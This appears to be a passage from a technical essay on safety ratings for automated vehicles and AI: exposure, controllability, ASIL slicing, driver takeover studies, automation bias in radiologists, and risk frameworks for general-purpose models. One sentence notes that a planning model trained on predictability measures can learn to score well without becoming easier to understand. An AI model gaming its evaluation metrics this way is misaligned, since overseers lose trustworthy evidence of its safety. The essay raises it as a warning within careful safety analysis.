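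Take a detector that misses a pedestrian 10⁻⁶ times per hour in clear air and 10⁻³ times per hour in fog, with 1% of driving in fog. Its average miss rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

An engineer who knows only this average, and multiplies it by 1% to find the misses in fog, gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The correct figure is

0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 91 times as high. In a fleet of 200,000 cars that each drive 8,000 hours, the engineer would expect about 180 misses in fog, and there would be 16,000. Fog accounts for 1% of the driving but 91% of the misses, so exposure to fog is 1% by the ISO 26262 definition and 91% by the definition in the bus study.

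Multiplying by 1% is fine if the engineer starts from the miss rate in fog. ISO 21448's rate formula also avoids the error, because its exposure term is the chance of a dangerous situation given the hazardous behaviour. The ASIL table doesn't avoid it, because it contains no failure rate. A rare situation lowers the rating by the same amount whether the system fails there as often as elsewhere or a thousand times as often.

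Ordinary parts can also be more likely to fail in the situations where failure is more dangerous. A leaky connector, for example, fails in the rain, when the road is also slippery. A learned model tends to fail in rare situations, because a situation that is rare on the road is usually rare in the training data as well. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that learned models perform badly when conditions shift away from their training data, and that their error rate in use can exceed the rate on the test set. The exposure discount is therefore largest in the situations where a learned model is most likely to fail. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting extra images of rare conditions such as fog, but only for the conditions they have thought of.

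### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 treats the cause of the behaviour, called a triggering condition, separately from exposure. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard's diagrams assign it a factor called occurrence, which is the probability of encountering it while the system is in use. Exposure then covers only the conditions in which the resulting hazard can lead to harm.

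For the car that brakes falsely under bridges, the triggering condition is the bridge, and its occurrence is how often the car passes under one. Exposure is how often another vehicle is close behind, which is what makes the braking dangerous. If traffic is denser near bridges, the team has to estimate exposure at bridges rather than on the road in general.

The roles are less obvious in an example from Putze and colleagues, in which an automated car follows a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can't detect the load properly, so the car doesn't leave the extra distance it should. The ice on the roof is the triggering condition, and the short distance becomes dangerous when the ice starts to fall. The car also has a badly specified evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, which may take it into the path of a vehicle in the next lane. For this flaw, the falling ice is the triggering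 condition. A team has to decide what role each condition plays in each chain of events, or it may discount the same rare event twice.

Putze and colleagues find that ISO 21448 describes occurrence in a note but never defines it. The standard also borrows its definition of exposure from ISO 26262. That definition refers to a failure mode, but ISO 21448 covers hazards in which nothing has failed. Putze and colleagues propose replacing the failure mode with the hazardous behaviour under analysis. Earlier researchers treated exposure and occurrence inconsistently. Researchers in the German PEGASUS project quantified exposure by estimating how often triggering conditions occur. In a 2021 study, Erwin de Gelder and colleagues simulated two triggering conditions without considering how often either would occur.

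Some engineers want to use the distinction to lower the ASIL. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) rates some hazards ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads, but argues that the triggers for these hazards are very rare and that needlessly high ratings make testing and development more expensive.

The observation is right, but it doesn't justify a lower ASIL. How often a trigger occurs helps determine how often the system misbehaves, which the ASIL excludes by design. The paper's own example supports a narrower claim, that a team may rate a rare situation separately. The paper argues that a cruise control fault at high speed on a city road is unlikely because speed limits and corners keep cars slow there. High speed on a city road is a rare situation, not just a rare trigger. Deciding how finely to divide situations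 this way is difficult.

### Slicing situations until each one is rare

False full braking is dangerous in dense motorway traffic. If this traffic takes up 20% of operating time, exposure is E4, and with S2 and C3 the result is ASIL C. If the team divides this traffic by five speed bands and four kinds of vehicle behind, it gets 20 situations. If these are equally common, each takes up 1% of operating time, is rated E3 and gets ASIL B. Splitting each one evenly into wet and dry roads gives 40 situations of 0.5% each, which are rated E2 and get ASIL A, even though the car is no safer.

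Slicing works because the standard gives a hazard the highest ASIL found in any of its situations, and the highest of 40 As is still an A. If the team added up the risks instead, as Putze and colleagues propose, the 40 slices would total the original 20% and the splitting would change nothing.

Analysts can divide operating situations too finely without meaning to. For buses that accelerate and brake automatically, the Federal Transit Administration study lists options for speed, traffic, pedestrians, road, weather, light, passengers and load. Combining them in every possible way would give about 31,000 situations. If these were equally common, each would take up 0.003% of operating time, and none could be rated higher than E2 by duration. The analysts did not do this, noting that situations need enough detail for rating but must be "sufficiently broad to avoid inappropriate lowering of the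 ASIL".

Fixing the list of situations in advance is one way to keep them broad. NHTSA used only four variables in its lane-centring study: speed, type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. These give 96 combinations. The analysts ruled out impossible ones, such as very high speed on a local road, and used 48. A shared catalogue also helps, because a reviewer can ask why a team departed from it. VDA intends its catalogue as a common database for the industry.

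A team can also merge situations that have the same severity and controllability, and rate their combined exposure. Splitting wet from dry roads is then justified only if the wet road makes the crash worse or harder to avoid. A split that changes only exposure is suspicious. Merging situations that differ in severity or controllability would go too far. If "city road" included the few seconds a year at 120 km/h, the team would combine the severity of those seconds with the exposure of all city driving.

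This rule is harder to apply to a learned detector, because its errors may come from combinations of conditions that nobody would put in a catalogue, such as low sun on a wet road behind a white lorry. If there are 10,000 such combinations that don't overlap, and each makes up 0.001% of driving, a team that dismisses each one as too rare will have ignored 10% of all driving.

### The operational design domain as a limit

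The most direct way to reduce exposure is to keep the system out of the situation. A company can exclude fog from its car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to operate. Schildbach suggests restricting automated vehicles to well-defined environments, partly because driving anywhere may involve endless requirements. In the bus study, systems for parking in maintenance yards got ASIL A, while most of those for driving in service had hazards rated up to ASIL C. The Federal Transit Administration analysts attribute the difference to lower speeds as well as to fewer pedestrians and other vehicles.

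A written limit reduces exposure only if the car stays within it. If fog forms during a drive, the car has to recognise it and stop or hand over to a driver. Suppose fog lasts 20 minutes on average and the car needs 30 seconds to react. Exposure then falls to a fortieth, and the example detector's misses in fog fall from 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But if the car fails to recognise fog one time in ten, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is higher than the rate of misses in clear air. The company could still truthfully state that fog is outside the domain.

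So the limit is only as effective as the component that checks whether the car has crossed it. The detector's own confidence is a poor guide because, as Mohseni and colleagues point out, learned models can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data. A separate instrument that measures visibility would be better because it doesn't share the detector's weaknesses.

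A narrower domain can also raise exposure to the situations that remain in it, since exposure is a share of operating time. Putze and colleagues note that a system restricted to traffic jams is more likely to have a lorry in front of it. A shuttle that drives only in a pedestrian zone is near pedestrians almost all the time, although its low speed makes the harm less severe. Limiting the domain is worthwhile when the situations it removes are worse than the ones that take up more of the operating time as a result.

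Exposure can change after release, too. Drivers who used to wait for fog to lift may set out because they trust the car. If the share of driving in fog rises from 1% to 2%, the misses in fog double, even though the detector hasn't changed. The system can also make new situations possible. Buses in service rarely reverse, but the Federal Transit Administration analysts expect that automatic braking in reverse could let buses reverse in more places and without a helper. A bus company that had rated reversing as rare would then have to rate it again.

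Such changes are another reason to doubt that exposure figures from human driving apply to an automated car. Putze and colleagues criticise de Gelder's study because its exposure figures came from experienced drivers following a prescribed route. They want each such value validated for the system being assessed, or at least a reason why validation is unnecessary. Before release, a company can get a first estimate of exposure by having its own route planner choose the test routes. After release, it can compare the assumed values with the fleet's records.

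### When an attacker chooses the situation

Dense motorway traffic may take up only 20% of a car's operating time, but an attacker who can trigger full braking remotely can wait for it. The failure and the situation are then fully dependent, so it makes no sense to discount the risk for the other 80% of the time.

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, therefore has no exposure rating. It combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility, which is rated from very low to high. In one common method, analysts rate feasibility by scoring the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the system, and the window of opportunity. For physical harm, the impact classes follow the severity classes of ISO 26262.

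An attack that takes an expert three months and requires a device wired into the car has low feasibility. If somebody then sells a tool that does the same over the phone network, feasibility becomes high, but exposure, such as the share of time the car spends on motorways, doesn't change. The window of opportunity differs from exposure because it measures when an attacker can get access to the car, not when a failure would hurt somebody.

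Feasibility isn't a probability either, because it measures how hard an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out. An easy attack with no reward may never happen. But engineers can at least test how much effort an attack takes, while motives are hard to estimate and can change quickly.

Learned models make it harder to separate safety from security. Mohseni and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation of the input as a security matter, including changes to an image that no person would notice, and leave natural disturbances to safety. A stop sign that the detector can't recognize because of ordinary graffiti is a triggering condition, and the team can estimate how often cars encounter one. If somebody designs a sticker to cause the same error, the number of such signs on the road today is little help in predicting how many there will be later. The model's error may be identical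 in both cases, so the team has to assess it for both safety and security.

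## Controllability of the event once it has begun

Controllability rates how easily a driver can prevent harm, assuming that the failure and the dangerous situation have already occurred. For example, a lane-centring system steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. If it stops detecting the markings on a gentle bend, the car drifts towards the verge, but most drivers with a hand on the wheel will steer it back almost without noticing. If it turns the wheel sharply at 120 km/h, few drivers will be able to regain control.

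### The classes, and whose reactions count

ISO 26262 has four controllability classes, and an annex links three of them to the share of people who can avoid the harm.

| Class | Description | Share who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

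C0 is for events that only distract the driver, such as a radio that suddenly gets louder. C3 covers a very wide range, including both an event that 11% of drivers fail to control and one that nobody can control.

Sources disagree about whose reactions count. The vocabulary of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) refers to the "timely reactions of the persons involved", and a note explains that these can include the driver, the passengers and people near the vehicle. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), from an EU-funded glossary, repeats both the definition and the note. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) instead quotes the definition as referring to the reactions of the driver. The ISO text settles the question for now, though ISO lists the vocabulary as due for revision. The driver is usually the one who has to react, but the consultancy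 Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

The wider reading matters when a car brakes hard without cause. Its driver can do little in the first second, but the driver behind can prevent the crash. A team that counted only the first driver would rate the event C3 even if the only other car were far behind with an attentive driver.

The definition also allows for support from external measures, meaning those outside the system under assessment. Automatic brakes in the car behind count as an external measure, but a backup computer inside the braking system does not. This distinction becomes important when there is no driver.

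### Detection, recovery and the power to intervene

Controllability is easy to confuse with detectability, which is how likely a design's own checks are to detect a fault. Engineers often rate detectability in failure mode effects analysis, a method that starts from individual faults and works out their consequences. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study sponsored by NHTSA, leaves out this rating because there was no finished design whose checks could be assessed. Detecting a fault doesn't make the event controllable. If a warning sounds a fifth of a second before the car leaves the road, the fault has been detected, but the driver has no time to respond. A driver can also steer back into the lane without knowing that something failed.

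Recovery after the harm is also separate from controllability. An ambulance that arrives quickly may make an otherwise fatal injury survivable, which affects severity, but the driver has still failed to control the event.

Controllability has another meaning in AI. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, calls an AI system controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. This is a property of the machine, whereas controllability in ISO 26262 is the chance of a good outcome in one situation. A driverless pod with an emergency stop button is controllable under TS 8200 even if it hits people before any passenger can reach the button. An event that a pedestrian can easily avoid by stepping aside is controllable under ISO 26262, although she has no power over the pod. *Data Driven Quantitative Evaluation of Safety Controllability for Automated Vehicle*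 (2025) adds a third sense, the ability to keep an automated vehicle safe when it has faults.

### Testing whether drivers cope

Teams set most controllability ratings by discussion. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) describes hazard analysis in the car industry as desk work with large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability". According to *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), the standard's annex lists driving situations and the reactions that would avoid harm in each, but is less clear on how to build evidence for the chosen controllability class.

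A team can test controllability by recruiting drivers, triggering the fault without warning on a test track or in a simulator, and counting how many cope. It has to decide beforehand what coping means, for example staying in the lane. Under the ISO 26262 annex, a test with 20 drivers can support a C2 rating if all 20 succeed. This test comes from an earlier industry code of practice. A newer code for automated driving, from the European carmakers' research council EUCAR (2022), covers controllability together with customer clinics, in which ordinary customers try out a product.

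Twenty successes prove less than C2 requires. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04,

which is below 5%. The test therefore supports the claim that at least 85% can cope, with 95% confidence. (The exact bound is 86%.) C2 starts at 90%. The same calculation gives the number of drivers needed for other claims, and the number grows quickly if one driver fails.

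| Share of drivers who can cope | Drivers needed if all succeed | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 19 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 20-driver test can also fail a system that qualifies for C2. If 95% of drivers can cope, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. If 90% can, which is the border for C2, the chance is 12%. Carmakers can rarely prove C1 this way, because a driver who has experienced one surprise fault expects the next, so nearly every trial needs a new driver.

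The choice of drivers matters as much as their number. Kugler Maag notes that the rating assumes average drivers, so the team has to define what an average driver is. Testing twenty of the carmaker's own employees on a weekday morning could overstate controllability, because they are likely to be better rested and more familiar with the car than customers driving on a Friday night.

### A driver who supervises the car

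The industry sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over at once if something goes wrong. Level 4 and 5 cars need no driver, although a Level 4 car is limited to certain conditions.

The controllability rating of a Level 2 system depends on whether the driver is watching. Brewer and colleagues therefore rated such systems twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a driver who has stopped paying attention, and treated that inattention as foreseeable misuse. They cite simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking reactions by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Other studies they cite suggest that drivers need around ten seconds to refocus on the road.

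Delays of that size can turn a near miss into a serious crash. Suppose a stationary car comes into view 100 metres ahead on a motorway, and the automation doesn't react. At 120 km/h, a driver who starts to brake hard after 0.9 seconds stops just short of the car. A driver who brakes 0.8 seconds later hits it at about 74 km/h, and one who brakes 1.5 seconds later hits it at about 101 km/h.

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 experiments and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with results from individual studies ranging from under one second to almost twenty. The mean is of little use for choosing a controllability class, because the class depends on how many drivers are too slow, and a few very slow drivers hardly change the mean.

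Drivers can also fail to avoid a collision while watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in 2018 with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation ignored. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 out of 76 hit the object while looking straight at it. That is 28%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 39%, so the event would be C3. The rate may be somewhat lower on real roads, because people on a test track may trust the organisers to keep them safe, and a rubbish bag hardly justifies an emergency stop.

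Monkhouse and colleagues offer an explanation for such crashes by modelling driving as a task shared between a person and a machine, each with its own picture of the surroundings. Safety depends partly on the driver's beliefs about the machine, which come mostly from using it. A driver who has watched the car stop behind a hundred vehicles expects it to stop behind the next one. If it doesn't, she may not realise until she has too little room left to avoid a crash.

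Drivers' beliefs about what their car can do are hard to get right. Monkhouse and colleagues found two Audi models with similar traffic-jam assistants, only one of which could steer around a stranded vehicle. A driver who switches from one car to the other could easily expect too much. They also describe a vehicle cutting in from the next lane, which an attentive driver would anticipate. Adaptive cruise control may not brake until the vehicle is well into the lane, and then may not be allowed to brake hard enough. Their model can help analysts find such mismatches, but it comes with no method for turning them into a controllability class.

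NHTSA's main investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, ran from August 2021 to April 2024 and provides evidence from outside experiments. The agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and sorted 467 of them into three patterns.

| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
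| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |

Investigators could determine when the hazard became visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged.

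These figures aren't enough to derive a controllability class, because they leave out every driver who took over in time. If a million drivers had faced such hazards, 211 crashes would be an excellent result. The figures do show that five seconds of visibility doesn't guarantee a reaction, which a team might otherwise assume without testing.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added warnings and checks through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable supervised system, after reports that cars had run red lights. Among other things, it examined how much time drivers had to respond.

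### Whether rarer failures make supervision worse

A driver has good reason to watch a car that makes a mistake every ten minutes, but watching becomes very dull if the car goes a year between mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 for operators of automated plants, who have to step in only when something unusual happens and get little practice at doing so.

The cleanest evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from outside driving. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged the interpretation of this result. They found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer,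 which suggests that people had answered too quickly and often knew it. A baggage screener can make this kind of correction by calling a suitcase back, but a driver at 120 km/h can't.

People therefore probably get worse at catching each failure as failures become rarer. The car does not necessarily become more dangerous, because there are also fewer failures to catch. The figures below are invented.

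| How often the automation fails | Share of failures the driver misses | Failures that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 1% | One in 10,000 hours |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10% | One in 10,000 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 50% | One in 20,000 hours |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 100% | One in 100,000 hours |

Between the first two rows, the automation becomes ten times more reliable, but the road gets no safer because the driver misses a larger share of the failures. That share can't exceed 100%, so further improvements in reliability eventually reduce accidents proportionally. The difficult range is in the middle, where the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough that the driver needs to intervene.

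The same change can raise the ASIL from B to D if S3 and E4 stay the same and controllability moves from C1 to C3 because drivers have stopped watching. The ASIL does not include the failure rate, so a more reliable system can face stricter requirements. This is reasonable, since the car now depends on the system for something the driver used to do. A controllability test done early in a product's life may therefore be out of date once customers have come to trust the product.

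### A professional who checks a model's advice

A radiologist who reviews a model's reading of a scan has minutes to catch an error, while the driver has seconds. For the radiologist, reaction time is a smaller obstacle to controlling errors than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. The radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

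| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

On the car scale, even the most experienced group would fall well within C3. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have done better with no suggestion. A wrong category also isn't always dangerous. Users would soon stop trusting a model that is wrong on 30% of scans but would keep trusting one that is wrong on 0.4%, so errors in ordinary use may be harder to catch than those in the experiment.

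Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group got correct advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, but because the doctors were randomly assigned, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

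A risk assessment that uses the professional's ordinary error rate can underestimate how many of the model's errors go uncaught. In the hospital example, the model misses 40 fractures in 10,000 scans. If a radiologist working alone misses 10% of fractures, a team that multiplies the two figures expects four fractures to get past both. If the radiologist instead accepts 54% of the model's errors, as the most experienced group in Dratsch's study did, the number is about 22. The radiologist and the model may also overlook the same faint fractures even without bias, which would raise the number further.

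The hospital can reduce the bias by having the radiologist record a reading before the model's result appears, but this uses up the time the model was supposed to save. Showing her the result first is faster, but the hospital should then rate her check by how often she catches the model's errors after seeing its result.

### The driverless car as C3

When nobody is driving, the simplest choice is to rate every hazard C3, the most cautious class. Brewer and colleagues did this for Levels 4 and 5 because they had no basis for choosing another class. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262, and some planned vehicles had no steering wheel or pedals. They also could not assume that another system would step in, since no rule required one.

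The standard's definition of controllability includes other road users, so the usual reason for rating every event C3, that nobody can react, is too strong. If a driverless car brakes without cause on a quiet road, the driver behind can avoid the crash as easily as if the car in front had a driver. But C3 is plainly right when the car swerves into oncoming traffic or drives at a pedestrian who is facing the other way. Rating every event C3 is therefore a cautious convention, and a team could justify C2 or C1 for particular events with evidence about the people outside the car.

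The convention also affects parts that have nothing to do with automation. If power steering fails in an ordinary car, for example, the driver can usually pull harder on the wheel, so a team might choose C2. With S3 and E4, that gives ASIL C. In a driverless car, the same failure is rated C3, which raises the requirement to ASIL D even though the part is identical. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) argues that such stringent requirements raise development costs and make it harder to reuse parts whose functions and failure modes haven't changed.

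Safe Autonomy's 2019 blog post *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* warns against installing a part in a driverless car and keeping a controllability rating that assumed a human driver. If the steering becomes heavy, for example, someone or something has to do what the driver would have done. If that is the automated driving system, the carmaker has to show that it can do so, including when the failure happens halfway round a bend.

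A stronger objection to rating every hazard C3 is that the ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure. A car that reaches the hard shoulder after a computer failure gets the same rating as one that stops in the fast lane.

### Rating the fallback and the car's predictability

Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless lorry company Torc Robotics, propose restoring the missing information by splitting controllability into two ratings. Transferability (T) is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. Predictability (P) is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own response.

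| Class | Transferability, T | Predictability, P | Penalty for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seamless transfer to a fully redundant system | All four measures stay within their limits | 0 |
| 1 | Reliable fallback with reduced functions | Measures usually stay within their limits, and the exceptions have explanations | 0 |
| 2 | Fallback works only under some conditions, and may just stop in the lane | One or more measures fail in identifiable conditions or for some kinds of observer | 1 |
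| 3 | No fallback, or one that often fails or acts too late | One measure fails systematically, or several fail together | 2 |

They combine the two ratings with the rule

C = min(3, T + penalty),

where the minimum keeps the result from going above C3. Suppose the main computer of a driverless lorry fails on a motorway. The fallback usually brings the lorry to the hard shoulder in time, so transferability is T1. In heavy rain, however, drivers behind can't tell whether the lorry is about to stop or only changing lanes, so predictability is P2 and carries a penalty of 1. The result is min(3, 1 + 1) = 2, or C2. If predictability fell to P3, the sum would be 3 and the result C3, the same as for a lorry with no fallback.

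A team claiming a transferability class must state the operating conditions and the type of fault. It must also report how long the system took to detect the fault and start the fallback, when the vehicle reached a safe state, where it stopped, and how often the manoeuvre succeeded. The class depends on the lower confidence bound of that success rate. Unlike a driver, a computer does not learn to expect the fault when the test is repeated. The rule about successful trials is still the same, so a claim of 99% needs 299 successful handovers in a row for each combination of fault type and operating conditions.

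Shinde and colleagues also compare what the fallback is designed to do with what it can do in a given place. A lorry designed to pull onto the shoulder may be classed as T1, but in a tunnel without a shoulder it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. They treat a gap of one class as a reason to qualify the claim, test further or keep the lorry out of such tunnels. If the gap is two classes or more, they consider the claim invalid in that place.

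Predictability has four measures: how closely the motion matches what people expect in that setting, how clear the vehicle's intention is, whether its signals agree with its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four sets the class. Clarity of intention, for example, depends on the probabilities that an observer assigns to the vehicle's possible aims:

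clarity = 1 − H / log n,

where n is the number of possible aims and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a pedestrian gives even odds that the lorry will stop for her or drive on, clarity is 0. If she thinks it 90% likely to stop, clarity is about 0.53. The timing matters too. If she has to decide within four seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the lorry's intention must be clear after 2.5 seconds.

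People outside the vehicle need more than predictability to avoid harm. A lorry that rolls steadily towards a stalled car is easy to predict, but the people in the car may have no time to get out. The rule does not penalise this lorry. To rate controllability as ISO 26262 defines it, a team would also have to estimate how many people in that position could escape.

The choice of rule is also open to argument, because adding class numbers faces the same objection as the sum rule for ASILs. Shinde and colleagues call their rule an illustrative convention and name two alternatives: taking the worse of the two classes, or having experts fill in a table for each kind of scenario. Taking the worse class would change the result for four of the 16 combinations. The result would be stricter for a seamless fallback in a vehicle that is hard to predict (T0 with P3 becomes C3 instead of C2), but more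 lenient for T2 with P2, which becomes C2 instead of C3.

The largest gap is in the thresholds. The T classes use words such as "usually" and "conditional" where the C classes use 99% and 90%, so nobody yet knows whether a C2 assigned by this rule means that people avoid harm in at least 90% of cases. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibration for each type of vehicle, set of conditions and kind of observer. They propose a method but report no trial of it on a real vehicle.

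The paper also leaves unclear what a carmaker may do with the result. It feeds the combined class into the ASIL table and notes that good ratings go with lower levels there, but it also states that the class only supplements the official controllability rating and must not relax the ASIL. For the lorry, with S3 and E4, the answer determines whether ASIL C or ASIL D applies.

### Counting one fallback twice

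Suppose the lorry's main computer fails once in 100,000 hours and the fallback succeeds in 99 of 100 cases. The lorry is then out of control once in ten million hours. A team could use the fallback to argue for a lower controllability class, and so for a lower ASIL, and then present the same fallback as the safety measure that satisfies this ASIL. In effect, the team would multiply by 1/100 twice and expect the lorry to be out of control once in a billion hours.

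Shinde and colleagues don't allow a team to count a fallback both towards transferability and as a measure that meets the resulting ASIL, unless the fallback's availability is part of the definition of the system under assessment and the team justifies relying on it in that hazardous event. They apply the same restriction to driving behaviour that makes the vehicle more predictable.

ISO 26262 has a stricter rule for ordinary systems. Teams must rate hazards as if the system's internal safety mechanisms didn't exist, so a fallback inside the system can't improve the controllability class. The team counts the fallback later, when it shows how the design meets the ASIL. This approach is cleaner because each measure has one place in the argument. Its drawback, which led to the proposal, is that a driverless vehicle with an excellent fallback starts from the same C3 as a vehicle without one.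 This matters less than it seems, because the team can still get credit for the fallback at the later stage and can use the T ratings at that stage to report how well it works.

A success rate from testing can be misleading even when the team counts it only once. Shinde and colleagues warn against using the predictability measures both to train the planning model and to prove that it is safe, because a model can learn to score well without becoming easier to understand. They also want fallback tests to be independent of the simulations used to develop the main system.

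The main system and the fallback can also fail for the same reason. Suppose both use cameras, 90% of the main system's failures happen in fog, and the fallback fails in half of those cases. In the remaining cases it still fails only once in a hundred. With the main system failing 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the lorry is out of control

10⁻⁵ × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour,

or about once in 220,000 hours. That is 45 times as often as the team would calculate from tests in which it switched off the main computer on clear days.

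## Rating general-purpose AI models with these terms

The computer in a driverless lorry has one job, so a team can name the event, the kind of road and the people nearby if it fails, and then rate the danger. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has many uses, and the same output can differ in severity, exposure and controllability from one use to another. Suppose the model gives a drug dose that is ten times too high. The error hurts nobody in a crime novel, but it could kill someone if it appears in a leaflet for patients. A pharmacist who read it at work would probably notice it.

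Developers usually can't list a general-purpose model's uses in advance, because customers choose them after release. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specified requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She argues it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for any.

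### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf's framework keeps the structure of the MIL-STD-882E matrix, which combines a severity category with a probability level. She replaces the severity categories with ones written for language models and similar systems.

| Category | Harm to people | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or direct harm | Significant loss of systems or assets, or irreversible significant environmental impact |
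| 2, critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors for many people | Considerable loss of assets, or reversible significant environmental impact |
| 3, major | Injury, or consequential errors for a few people | Moderate loss of assets, or reversible environmental impact |
| 4, minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm | Negligible loss of assets, or minimal environmental impact |

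This scale covers harms that the car scale leaves out. A model that wrongly refuses housing support to one family causes a category 3 harm, and one that wrongly refuses it to 50,000 families causes a category 2 harm. Because severity here already depends on the number of people affected, a team that also counts every wrongful refusal under frequency counts the families twice. The categories also overlap. If a chatbot's cooking advice leads to a burn, the injury suggests category 3 or 4, but the burn is also "direct harm", which is in category 1.

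The framework also requires an operational design domain for each use. Khlaaf describes it under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which the harm arises, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards that arise when the options under these headings interact. Her lists contain 17 applications, 8 types of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which give about 18,000 combinations even before counting the parts of the system. Choosing the application first reduces this to about 1,000, which makes the task manageable.

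One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data contain too few images of some groups. When doctors use it on patients with darker skin, it is more likely to label a cancer as benign. She gives this hazard the code 2B, meaning critical and probable, which is a high risk in the military matrix. She doesn't explain why she chose either rating. A missed cancer can kill, which would justify severity category 1, and she cites no data for the likelihood rating of B. Methods for estimating likelihood are outside the scope of her paper.

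Khlaaf rates biased text from a language model as critical and occasional, and gives its probability as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. That range covers both "occasional" and "probable" under the military standard's example limits. A 5% probability would therefore make the risk serious under her limits but high under the standard's. She also doesn't say whether the probability is per answer or per some other unit. If one answer in 1,000 is biased, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get about seven biased answers a year.

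The framework suits a hospital or bank that builds a model into a product, because the hospital or bank knows how the model will be used and can collect data on that use. It suits the model's developer less well. Khlaaf wants a risk assessment for each intended use, but someone misusing a model won't stay within those uses. Just as a car may have to recognise fog to stay within its stated domain, limiting a model to its intended uses reduces exposure only if something enforces the limit.

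### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes AI models and scores their hazards numerically. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, but note that NVIDIA was not then developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models).

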